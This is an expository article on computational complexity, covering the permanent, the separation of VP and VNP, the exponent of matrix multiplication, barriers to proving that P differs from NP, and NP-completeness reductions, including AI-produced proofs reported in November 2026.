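The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s that records which people can do which jobs is the number of ways to fill all the jobs. The matching algorithm can easily determine whether there is at least one way, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

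Valiant also defined VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP. VP consists of families of polynomials with polynomially many variables, polynomially bounded degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits. VNP consists of families obtained by summing such polynomials over all 0/1 settings of some extra variables, and there may be exponentially many settings. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP because it can be written as such a sum, with an extra variable for each matrix entry that marks whether the entry is chosen. The polynomial being summed is simple, and it equals the product of the chosen entries if there is exactly one in each row and column, and 0 otherwise.

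The permanent is also complete for VNP over most fields. (A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers or the whole numbers modulo a prime.) Over fields where the permanent is complete, VP and VNP differ exactly when it has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that they differ, and OpenAI published another later that day. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c > 0, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Before that, as Chukhin and colleagues note, the best lower bound for any explicit polynomial of polynomially bounded degree in t variables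 was of order t log t.

VP and VNP differ over every field, but the bound on the permanent doesn't hold over fields where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Other polynomials in VNP are hard over those fields.

With c = 1, the bound equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), an exponent that grows without limit but very slowly. For n = 2^27, the logarithm is 27 and the exponent is 3, so the bound is n³, or 2^81. A matrix of that size has about 134 million rows, and any circuit for its permanent needs nearly n² gates just to read its n² entries. At n = 256, the bound is only n², the same as the number of entries. The theorem therefore rules out every polynomial bound on circuit size for large enough n, but it establishes little about matrices of practical size, for which the number of gates needed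 may well be close to 2^n.

A day later OpenAI proved a stronger bound of 2^(c(log n)²/(log log n)²). *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) lists this bound among the consequences of a new geometric method. If we ignore constants, OpenAI's bound overtakes Anthropic's only at around n = 2^1000.

These results also answer Valiant's original question of how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). For larger permanents, the determinant's matrix must be larger than the permanent's. *The determinantal complexity of the 4×4 permanent is 15* (2026) shows that a permanent with four rows needs a 15-by-15 matrix. For n rows, Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004 that the size must be at least n²/2, and it is now known to grow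 faster than any polynomial in n.

### Rank and diagonalization

Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof derives its two cases from a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s for comparing multidimensional tables of numbers. The proof handles one case by diagonalization and the other by a rank argument.

The polynomial (x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀y₁₀)(u₁v₁ + … + u₁₀v₁₀), which has four groups of ten variables, shows what rank can and cannot prove. Its coefficients form a 100-by-100 table with a row for each pair of an x and a u, and a column for each pair of a y and a v. The table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 100. The polynomial is therefore not a sum of fewer than 100 products in which one factor contains only x and u variables and the other only y and v variables.

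But a circuit can compute the polynomial with 39 gates. It splits the variables differently, with x and y on one side and u and v on the other, and the table for that split has rank 1. Zhou uses polynomials of this type to show how far apart rank and circuit size can be. A small circuit breaks down into terms that each have low rank for some fairly even split of the groups, but the split may vary from term to term, so a proof must handle all these splits at once.

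Zhou gives a later proof that VP and VNP differ, using polynomials in which every two of k groups of variables share an index. Any fairly even split then separates many pairs of groups. With n variables per group, some of these polynomials need about n^(c√k) gates when n is large. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed power of n is enough for all of them.

Aaronson reports that both companies' proofs involve a difficult compression step and end with a diagonalization, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. The compression presumably serves the same purpose as efficient simulation in the time hierarchy theorem, since the argument can contradict every small circuit only if it can simulate those circuits efficiently enough. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001 to try to prove, using algebraic geometry,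 that the permanent is hard to compute.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 for algebraic circuits. OpenAI had stated the upper bound for complex numbers in October, and others soon extended it to every field. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof and explains how to adapt it to circuits that use only whole-number constants. The new lower bound also holds over every field.

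Zhou's account of the lower bound shows how a single calculation can cover every method. In Strassen's theory, multiplying two n-by-n matrices corresponds to adding up all products a_ij · b_jk · c_ki, where each pair of the three tables shares an index with n possible values. A method that uses r multiplications corresponds to a different pattern, in which all three tables share a single index with r values. The method works by converting that single index into the three pairwise ones.

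OpenAI assigns every such pattern a weight that no conversion can increase. We can picture the three tables at the ends of three arms of length 1 that meet at a point. A pairwise index has weight 2 log n, where 2 is the distance between its two tables, so the three pairwise indexes together have weight 6 log n. An index with r values that all three tables share has weight (8/3) log r. A method exists only if (8/3) log r is at least 6 log n, so r must be at least n^(9/4).

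If the tables lie on a straight line instead, the same calculation gives only n², the size of the output. The difficult part is proving that consistent prices exist for the three-armed arrangement.

A circuit may also use division and other shortcuts, but these can save at most a factor of two. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch gives the resulting bound of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Unlike the bound for the permanent, it has no unknown constant, and it exceeds n² when n is greater than 16. For n = 10,000, the bound is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the school method.

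The bound applies to individual sizes because a good method for one size also works for larger ones. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to blocks, and then to blocks within those blocks, gives a method with exponent log₂ 7, about 2.81. In the same way, a method that beat n^2.25 by more than a factor of two at any one size would lead to an exponent below 9/4.

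### From algebraic to Boolean circuits

An algebraic circuit can only add, subtract, multiply and perhaps divide the numbers it receives. A Boolean circuit works on their bits, so it can also compare them, shift digits or pack several small numbers into one large one. A lower bound for algebraic circuits therefore need not hold for Boolean circuits, just as the lower bound for sorting by comparisons does not apply to radix sort.

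The two kinds of circuit also have to meet different requirements. An algebraic circuit must produce the right polynomial, with every coefficient correct, while a Boolean circuit for the same problem only has to give the right answers when the inputs are bits. For example, x and x² are different polynomials, but they agree whenever x is 0 or 1.

Fortnow gives an example of how much this can matter. Deciding whether a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit of the kind that defines VP computes a nonzero polynomial. A randomized program can do this in polynomial time by evaluating the circuit at random points, because a nonzero polynomial of limited degree is rarely zero.

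Even the direct Boolean counterpart of the VP and VNP theorem would not settle P versus NP. It would show that counting the solutions of NP problems requires more than polynomially many gates in circuits of depth about (log n)², which is weaker than showing that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. The algebraic theorem doesn't imply even this weaker Boolean statement. Most known implications go from Boolean lower bounds to algebraic ones.

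Two weeks before Anthropic's proof, Chukhin and colleagues posted a proof that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that some problem whose "yes" answers a machine can check in time 2^(O(n)) needs at least 2^n/(2n) Boolean gates, which is close to the maximum. The second is that a version of VP differs from the corresponding version of VNP. If the second had turned out to be false, the first would have followed. But the second follows from the separation of VP and VNP over any field, so it is now known to be true, and the theorem leaves the first open.

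The same is true of matrix multiplication. No one has proved a Boolean lower bound of order n^2.25, and Gasarch concedes that Boolean circuits might achieve an exponent of 2, though informed opinion is against it.

The geometric method behind the 9/4 theorem has nevertheless produced one result about unrestricted Boolean circuits. On 25 November 2026, Daniel Weis used part of OpenAI's proof to show that an explicit problem in P needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where N is the input length and η is some positive constant. This was the first lower bound for a problem in P to grow faster than every fixed multiple of N. Shallow circuits of polynomial size can solve Weis's problem, so it isn't hard in any ordinary sense.

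Zhou extends the bound to satisfiability, using formulas in which every clause contains one variable and requires it to be true or false. Such a formula is satisfiable unless two clauses contradict each other. A circuit can check this by sorting the clauses by variable and comparing neighbours, which takes on the order of N log N gates. No lower bound for these formulas can exceed that order.

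## Barriers to proving that P differs from NP

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a proof that P differs from NP. It relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random satisfiability formulas, which supposedly ruled out a polynomial-time method. Sceptics knew that the proof contained a mistake before anyone had found it, because a similar problem, XOR-satisfiability, has solutions with the same properties but can be solved in polynomial time. Each clause in that problem fixes the parity of a few variables, so a program can solve it as a system of linear equations.

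A barrier result is a theorem that no proof method in a defined family can settle a given question, typically because the same method would also prove something false.

Such a theorem is about proofs, so it leaves open whether the problem is hard. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP despite the barriers. Aaronson put the probability at 96% in November 2026. His estimate had been 97% before AI companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time it takes to solve satisfiability, and 95% before they proved that VP and VNP differ.

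### Relativization

The oldest barrier concerns machines with an oracle. An oracle is a fixed set of strings, which can be as complicated as we like. A machine with an oracle can write down any string and find out in one step whether it belongs to the set. P^A is the class of yes-or-no problems that machines with oracle A can solve in polynomial time. NP^A is the corresponding class for machines that can also guess.

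Many proofs still work if every machine in them gets the same oracle. In the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, for example, if the simulated machine queries the oracle, the simulating machine can make the same query, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Theorists say that such a proof relativizes, meaning that its conclusion holds under every oracle.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle under which P equals NP and another under which they differ.

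The first oracle, A, can be any PSPACE-complete problem. Suppose a guessing machine uses A to solve some problem in polynomial time. A machine with polynomial memory can solve the same problem without guessing and without an oracle, by trying the guesses one at a time, reusing the same memory, and computing A's answers itself. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, so it reduces to A. A polynomial-time machine with access to A can carry out the reduction and look up the answer, so P^A contains all of NP^A, and the two classes are equal.

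The second oracle, B, makes guessing useful by hiding strings. Consider the problem of deciding, given n marks, whether B contains any string of length n. A guessing machine can guess the string and look it up, so the problem is in NP^B whatever B contains. To make it unsolvable in P^B, list all polynomial-time oracle machines M₁, M₂, and so on, so that Mᵢ stops within n^i + i steps. Start with an empty B, and do the following for each i in turn:

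1. Choose a length n that is greater than the length of any string looked up or added so far, and large enough that 2^n exceeds n^i + i.
2. Run Mᵢ on n marks, using B as it stands. Every lookup of a string of length n or more gives "no".
3. If Mᵢ outputs "yes", leave B as it is. It contains no string of length n, so Mᵢ is wrong.
4. If Mᵢ outputs "no", add to B a string of length n that Mᵢ did not look up. Mᵢ would still output "no", and it is now wrong.

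Step 4 always works because Mᵢ doesn't have time to look up every string of length n. At n = 20, a machine limited to n³ + 3 steps can look up at most 8,003 of the 1,048,576 strings of that length. Later stages add only longer strings, so they don't change the result of any earlier run. Every machine in the list is therefore wrong on some input, which means P^B and NP^B differ.

A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would also show that P^A differs from NP^A, which is false. A relativizing proof that P equals NP would fail in the same way under B. Any proof that settles the question must therefore include a step that fails under some oracle, so it can use diagonalization but cannot rely on it alone.

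The two oracles do not indicate whether P equals NP. In 1981 Charles Bennett and Gill showed that if coin tosses decide which strings belong to an oracle, P and NP differ relative to that oracle with probability 1. A theorem about interactive proofs later showed that this kind of result is unreliable evidence that two classes differ without an oracle.

### How IP = PSPACE escaped

In an interactive proof, a randomized verifier limited to polynomial time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power but may send false ones. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is "yes", and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it when the answer is "no".

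In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle under which some problems whose "no" answers are easy to check have no interactive proof. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a problem of this type. But by 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had found interactive proofs for all such problems, and Adi Shamir had extended their method to prove that IP equals PSPACE.

The key idea was arithmetization, which turns a formula into a polynomial. For instance, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 0 if x and y are both 0, and 1 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. The polynomial can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 5. Suppose the prover has to convince the verifier that exactly three settings of x and y make the formula true. All calculations are modulo a large prime.

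1. The prover sends the polynomial x + 1, which is the sum of x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, at which x + 1 equals 6. The prover sends 5 − 4y, which is the original polynomial with x = 5. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, at which 5 − 4y equals −7. The original polynomial gives 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 as well, so the verifier accepts.

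To claim that there are four such settings, a prover must send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at most at one point, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at the random x. The prover then needs another false polynomial to match that wrong value. In the last step, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial without the prover's help and almost certainly finds a mismatch. For a formula with 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds, whereas checking every setting would take 2^100 evaluations.

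Arithmetization turns a Boolean formula into a polynomial, which can be evaluated at values other than 0 and 1. An arbitrary oracle is just a set of strings, with no formula to convert, so the proof that IP equals PSPACE doesn't relativize. In fact, the two classes differ relative to almost every oracle.

Theorists are still finding statements that hold relative to an oracle but fail without one. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes an oracle, found by Bouland, Huang and colleagues, relative to which quantum computers can solve in polynomial time a problem that has no interactive proof. Without an oracle, every problem that quantum computers solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE and therefore has an interactive proof.

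### Algebrization

In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that combining arithmetization with diagonalization cannot settle P versus NP, although IP = PSPACE had given reason to hope that it could.

Aaronson and Wigderson supplemented the oracle A with a polynomial Ã, which has low degree in each variable and agrees with A wherever all the variables are 0 or 1. Some machines can query only A, while others can also query Ã. Access to Ã makes arithmetization possible again, because it supplies values at points where the variables are not all 0 or 1, such as x = 5. A proof that one class contains another algebrizes if it still works, for every A and Ã, when the machines of the larger class can use Ã and those of the smaller class only A. The proof that PSPACE is contained in IP algebrizes. A proof that one class is not contained in another algebrizes if it still works, for every A and Ã,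 when the machines of the first class can use Ã and those of the second only A.

Aaronson and Wigderson again needed two oracles to show that no algebrizing proof can settle P versus NP. With a suitable PSPACE-complete problem as the oracle A, P and NP are equal, because a machine can also compute the values of Ã in polynomial memory.

The other oracle is harder to build because a single lookup in the polynomial can depend on all 2^n strings of length n at once. Even so, a few lookups are not enough to reveal a hidden string. Suppose every lookup so far has given 0. A polynomial in n variables with degree at most 1 in each variable has 2^n coefficients, and each lookup puts one linear condition on them. After fewer than 2^n lookups, there is still a nonzero polynomial p of this form that equals 0 at every point the machine has tried. Because p is nonzero and has degree at most 1 in each variable,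 it must be nonzero at some string w of 0s and 1s.

Multiplying p by the polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string of 0s and 1s, then dividing by p(w), gives a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each variable. It matches all the lookups and describes an oracle in which w is the only string of length n. The machine cannot distinguish this oracle from one with no strings of that length, so Baker, Gill and Solovay's argument still works.

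A proof that P differs from NP must therefore use some property of computation that we can't exploit just by simulating a machine's steps or turning formulas into polynomials.

### Natural proofs

The lower bound for parity came from examining what happens inside shallow circuits, an approach that seemed to have little to do with oracles. The result raised hopes that similar arguments would eventually work for unrestricted circuits, but in 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why they probably would not.

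Razborov and Rudich noticed that nearly all these arguments have the same structure. Each works by identifying a property that functions with small circuits lack and showing that the hard function has it. For parity, one such property is that fixing all but k of the input bits never makes the function constant. Razborov and Rudich called a property natural if it meets three conditions.

The first condition, usefulness, is that no function with the property has small circuits of the kind in question. For parity, this follows from random restrictions, because for a suitable k, any small shallow circuit can be made constant by fixing all but k of its input bits.

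A property is constructive if a program can test for it in time polynomial in 2^n, given a function's full table of 2^n values. In the example, a program can try every way of fixing bits and check whether the remaining values are all the same. This takes at most 4^n lookups, the square of the table's length.

Largeness means that a random function has the property with reasonable probability, such as one half. The original definition allows the probability to be as low as one over a polynomial in 2^n. With n = 100 and k = 8, there are about 9 × 10³⁸ ways to fix 92 of the input bits. Each leaves 256 values of the function, and for a random function these are all the same with probability 2^−255. The chance that at least one of these choices makes a random function constant is therefore less than 10^−37.

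Razborov and Rudich used cryptography to explain why no natural property is likely to be useful against all polynomial-size circuits. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish it from a random function, even if the program can look up the function's values at inputs it chooses.

In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random m-bit string into 2m bits that no efficient program can tell from random ones. The function applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then does the same to that half using the second input bit, and so on through the input. The first bit of the final string is the output. A 20-bit input takes 20 stretches,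 although the function's full table has more than a million entries.

Suppose someone found a natural property that is useful against all polynomial-size circuits. It would give a way to distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones:

1. Look up the function's value at all 2^n inputs.
2. Test whether the resulting table has the property. By constructivity, this takes time polynomial in 2^n.
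3. If it does, conclude that the function is random. Otherwise, guess that it is pseudorandom.

A random function passes the test with reasonable probability because the property is large, but a pseudorandom function never passes, because it has small circuits and the property is useful.

This attack takes exponential time in n, so it matters only if the key is much longer than the input. Suppose a generator withstands every attack of up to 2^√m steps, where m is the key length. For a 10,000-bit key, that is 2^100 steps. A pseudorandom function with 25 input bits has a table of 2^25 entries (about 34 million). If the number of steps needed to test for the property is the cube of the table's length, the attack succeeds in 2^75 steps, fewer than the generator was supposed to withstand. The function still has polynomial-size circuits, because the key length is only 16n².

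So if generators this strong exist, no natural proof can show that satisfiability, or any other problem, needs more than polynomially many gates. Such a proof would provide an efficient way to break a code that cryptographers consider hard to break.

A proof can avoid the natural proofs barrier if the property it uses is not natural. For example, the property of needing a large circuit is useful by definition, and Shannon's count shows that nearly every function has it, so it cannot be constructive if strong pseudorandom functions exist. Diagonalization avoids the barrier because it lacks largeness. It proves something about one function, built to contradict each machine in a list, and doesn't provide a test that random functions would pass. Williams's proof that ACC0 does not contain NEXP avoids all three barriers by combining diagonalization with an algorithm that exploits the structure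 of ACC0 circuits.

The barrier also permits a proof that establishes a statement A naturally and then derives a strong lower bound from A by other means, as Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a given argument falls under a barrier. For example, it is unclear what relativization implies for circuits with few layers, and the property behind a lower bound can be difficult to identify.

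### The assumption behind natural proofs

The relativization and algebrization barriers are unconditional theorems. The natural proofs barrier is conditional because it depends on the existence of strong pseudorandom functions, which nobody has proved. If they exist, P differs from NP, because if P equaled NP, a program could find a key matching a function's values in polynomial time. The barrier therefore requires an assumption stronger than the statement it makes difficult to prove. If P differs from NP but strong pseudorandom functions don't exist, a natural proof might still work.

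No natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm problem requires exponential-size circuits, and this result needs no unproven assumption. The problem is to find x given g^x modulo a prime, and some pseudorandom functions are secure if it is hard. Through the attack above, a natural proof that the problem requires exponential-size circuits would lead to much smaller circuits for it, which is a contradiction.

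An OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. It solves 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three variables per clause) in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent becomes a negligible fraction of the number of variables n as n grows. Finding the key of a pseudorandom function is a problem in NP, so it reduces to 3-SAT, and one could try to find the key with this algorithm. The refutation might therefore seem to threaten the general assumption.

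This attack is worse than trying every key. The usual translation into 3-SAT needs a variable for each bit of the key and each gate of the circuit that computes the function. If a function has a 1,000-bit key and a circuit of a million gates, the formula has about a million variables. By OpenAI's bound, the algorithm takes up to about 2^(n · log log n/√(log n)) steps on n variables, ignoring constants. That is about 2^967,000 steps for this formula, compared with 2^1,000 for trying every key. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through n cities. The translation into 3-SAT uses so many variables that the new algorithm doesn't improve on the old running time of roughly 2^n.

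Even a much more compact translation wouldn't be enough. The barrier only requires that a generator withstand attacks of up to 2^(m^δ) steps for some fixed δ greater than 0, such as 1/2, as in the example with the 10,000-bit key, or 1/100. If the formula had only as many variables as the key has bits, the exponent of the new algorithm would be about m · log log m/√(log m), which is greater than m^0.99 for large m. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the algorithm is therefore consistent with Stearns and Hunt's weaker 1990 conjecture that satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1.

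Refuting that conjecture wouldn't necessarily remove the barrier either. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would still need 2^1,000 steps to find the key in the million-gate example, as many as trying every key. Ruling out every δ this way would require an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. Computational Complexity explains that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would also require such an algorithm, and that OpenAI's result is far from providing one.

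### Did the algebraic proofs face a barrier?

Aaronson thinks diagonalization should let the two proofs that VP and VNP differ avoid the natural proofs barrier. But that barrier applies to Boolean circuits, and it was never clear that a similar one applied to algebraic circuits.

In 2017 Forbes, Shpilka and Volk, and independently Grochow, Kumar, Saks and Saraf, defined an algebraic version of natural proofs. The proof uses a test polynomial instead of a property, and the test's variables stand for the coefficients of the polynomial being tested. The test must have a small circuit, and it must equal 0 for every polynomial that is easy to compute but not for the one being proved hard. Largeness then holds automatically, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere.

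The rank argument for the polynomial (x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀y₁₀)(u₁v₁ + … + u₁₀v₁₀) is of this type. The 100-by-100 table of its coefficients has determinant 1. The determinant is 0 for any sum of fewer than 100 products in which one factor uses only the x and u variables and the other uses only the y and v variables. The determinant therefore separates this polynomial from all such sums.

A barrier would exist if the easy polynomials were so varied that no small test equals 0 for all of them. Theorists then say that the easy polynomials contain a succinct hitting set. Cryptography provides good reasons to believe the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits, but Garlík and colleagues report that nobody has found a similarly compelling assumption for algebraic circuits. Assuming that succinct hitting sets exist only restates the barrier. According to *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset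 expansion* (2026), Forbes, Shpilka and Volk constructed a stronger version of these sets, but only in special cases.

There is also some evidence against such a barrier. Over finite fields, small tests exist that equal 0 for everything in VP, although the known ones also equal 0 for everything in VNP and so cannot separate the two classes. Over the rational numbers, if the permanent needs exponentially large circuits, no small test equals 0 for everything in VNP. This would make it harder to prove that a polynomial lies outside VNP, but it wouldn't prevent a proof that the permanent lies outside VP. Any small test that equals 0 for everything in VP would then be nonzero for some polynomial in VNP, and so would separate the two classes.

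Some other barriers for algebraic methods are unconditional. Efremenko, Garg, Oliveira and Wigderson proved in 2018 that arguments based on matrix rank can give only limited lower bounds on tensor rank and Waring rank. These count the simple terms needed to build a multidimensional table and a polynomial, respectively, not the gates in a general circuit.

Aaronson suspects that there is an explanation of how the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but he hasn't worked it out. Their success is therefore weak evidence that anyone can overcome the barriers to proving that P differs from NP. Fortnow concludes that the algebraic theorem doesn't provide a technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

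### Could P versus NP be unprovable?

A barrier rules out some methods of proof, but a statement could also have no proof at all from the standard axioms of mathematics. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). A statement is independent of a set of axioms if they prove neither the statement nor its negation. The best-known statement independent of ZFC is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it.

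Cohen's method, called forcing, cannot show that P versus NP is independent. Forcing adds new infinite sets to a model of set theory but leaves the truth of every statement about whole numbers unchanged. P versus NP is equivalent to such a statement, because programs and their inputs can be encoded as numbers.

Even if the question were independent, it would still have an answer. If P equals NP, some program solves satisfiability in polynomial time, even if nobody can prove that it always does. Otherwise, every polynomial-time program gives a wrong answer on some formula, even if no single proof covers all the programs.

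In the early 1990s Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed that the second possibility would have a surprising consequence. They took Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and added every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test". Suppose P differs from NP, but even these axioms cannot prove it. The programs can be listed so that program i runs for at most n^i + i steps on an input of length n. Let f(i) be the length of the shortest formula on which program i fails.

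Let g be any computable function that Peano arithmetic can prove always gives an answer. If f(i) were at most g(i) for every i, then every i would pass the mechanical test of whether program i fails on some formula of length at most g(i). The statement that every i passes would be one of the added axioms, and P ≠ NP would follow from it. So f(i) must be greater than g(i) for infinitely many i.

This must hold even if g(i) is a tower of i exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)). Infinitely many programs would therefore each solve every formula up to an astronomical length in about n^i steps, where i is tiny compared with n. Satisfiability would be hard in theory but nearly easy over infinitely many enormous ranges of lengths. The argument doesn't rule out independence from Peano arithmetic alone. But the usual methods of proving that natural statements about whole numbers are independent of Peano arithmetic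 also show that they stay independent when the added axioms are included, so a proof by those methods here would imply this strange behaviour.

Researchers have proved that some much weaker systems cannot efficiently prove lower bounds. One method is to encode the claim "this function has a circuit with s gates" as a logical formula. Proving a lower bound then means refuting the formula, and researchers can study how long the refutation must be in a given system. Garlík and colleagues did this for Polynomial Calculus Resolution, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from polynomial equations. They proved that, over the field with two elements, this system has no polynomial-size proof, for any polynomial, that computing it takes more than polynomially many algebraic gates.

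This reflects the weakness of the system more than anything about the statements. The same paper shows that a somewhat stronger theory, VNC², can prove that algebraic circuits of fixed depth over finite fields need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent. VNC² is roughly strong enough for reasoning about determinants and other linear algebra.

Krajíček and Razborov conjectured that a more powerful system, Extended Frege, has no polynomial-size proof of any superpolynomial lower bound on Boolean circuits. Extended Frege is ordinary propositional logic with the option of introducing abbreviations. Unlike the usual barriers, a limit on a formal system also covers indirect proofs, as long as the system can carry out each step. Even if the conjecture is true, the lower bounds might still be provable in ZFC, which is far stronger than Extended Frege.

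Repeated failure to find a proof is also weak evidence. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch asks whether known techniques must be insufficient for a problem that AI hasn't solved within ten years. Gasarch answers "probably not", because AI may not have tried every connection between the parts of mathematics by then, and companies may lose interest. Even if known techniques are insufficient, new ones may yield a proof.

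AI has only just begun searching for an answer, at least in public. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a website where AI agents have been working on P versus NP since 22 November 2026. After about twenty hours they had 457 computer-checked lemmas but no sign that an answer was any closer. Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ had gone unproved since 1979 when it was proved on 23 November, the same day as that count.

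## How reductions carry conditional hardness

Reductions let one unproved assumption support many hardness results. Richard Karp, who found many of the first reductions, writes in *P Versus NP* that reductions have let researchers prove thousands of problems equivalent.

### A computation written as a formula

All of this starts from Cook's theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete, now called the Cook–Levin theorem. Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, proved much the same result at about the same time but did not publish it until 1973, as Johnson (2012) recounts in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*.

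The theorem covers every problem in NP, including problems nobody has thought of. Its proof uses the one thing they have in common, a machine that checks proposed solutions in polynomial time. If the machine takes at most T steps, it never gets past the first T squares of its tape. Cook, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, the 1971 paper that contains the theorem, describes a run of such a machine with three kinds of true-or-false variables:

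- One variable for each square, step and symbol is true if the square holds that symbol at that step.
- One variable for each square and step is true if the machine is reading that square at that step.
- One variable for each step and state is true if the machine is in that state at that step.

For 1,000 steps and a machine with three symbols and ten states, this comes to 4,010,000 variables.

The formula joins a long list of conditions with ANDs. Some require that at every step, each square holds exactly one symbol, and the machine reads exactly one square and is in exactly one state. Others require the tape to start with the given input, though the squares for the proposed solution may hold anything. Each step must also follow from the one before by the machine's rules. For example, if the machine is in state 2 and reads a 1 at step 7, it might have to be in state 4 at step 8. The last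 condition is that the machine accepts.

Values that meet all these conditions completely describe a run in which the machine accepts some proposed solution. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the answer to the original problem is "yes". A program can write the formula in polynomial time without knowing a solution.

Cook pointed out that the paper gives no lower bound for satisfiability. He offered the theorem only as evidence that satisfiability is difficult, since so many apparently hard problems reduce to it. He also remarked that the diagonal argument for the halting problem apparently could not be adapted to satisfiability. Four years later, Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracles helped explain why.

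### From three clauses to nine nodes

Satisfiability stays NP-complete when each clause has at most three literals (variables or their negations), a version called 3-SAT. A longer clause such as "a or b or c or d" can be split into "a or b or p" and "not p or c or d", where p is a new variable. Reducing 3-SAT to another problem therefore shows that the other problem is at least as hard as everything in NP.

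A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The independent set problem is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes with no edge between any two. MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard reduction from 3-SAT. Take this formula with three clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

1. Make one node for each of the nine literals.
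2. Draw an edge between every two nodes from the same clause. This gives three triangles.
3. Draw an edge between every two nodes that contradict each other, such as the x in the first clause and the "not x" in the second. There are six such pairs.
4. Ask whether the graph has an independent set of three nodes, one for each clause.

The formula is true when x is false and y is true. Picking one true literal from each clause gives, for example, y, y and "not x". These three nodes come from different triangles, and their literals cannot contradict each other because all are true at once, so the nodes form an independent set.

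Conversely, any independent set of three nodes contains exactly one node from each triangle, and no two of its nodes contradict each other. We can therefore make all three literals true at once. If the nodes are z, "not x" and z, setting x to false and z to true satisfies the formula, whatever y is.

The same recipe turns 1,000 clauses into 3,000 nodes. A fast method for independent set would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, which would build the graph, run the independent set method on it and return the answer. So if 3-SAT is hard, independent set is hard too.

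Translating a problem *into* 3-SAT does not show that the problem is hard. For example, repeating one literal in each clause turns a formula with two literals per clause into a 3-SAT formula, but Cook noted that the two-literal version can be solved in polynomial time.

The reduction proves that if independent set has a polynomial-time algorithm, then P equals NP. This implication is an unconditional theorem. The claim that independent set is hard also depends on the unproven premise that P differs from NP. Proving that premise would make the hardness unconditional. If P turned out to equal NP, the implication would still be true, but it would give no reason to think the problem is hard.

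Karp's 1972 paper added 19 problems to the list of NP-complete ones, and Garey and Johnson's 1979 book listed some 300.

### Exact exponents

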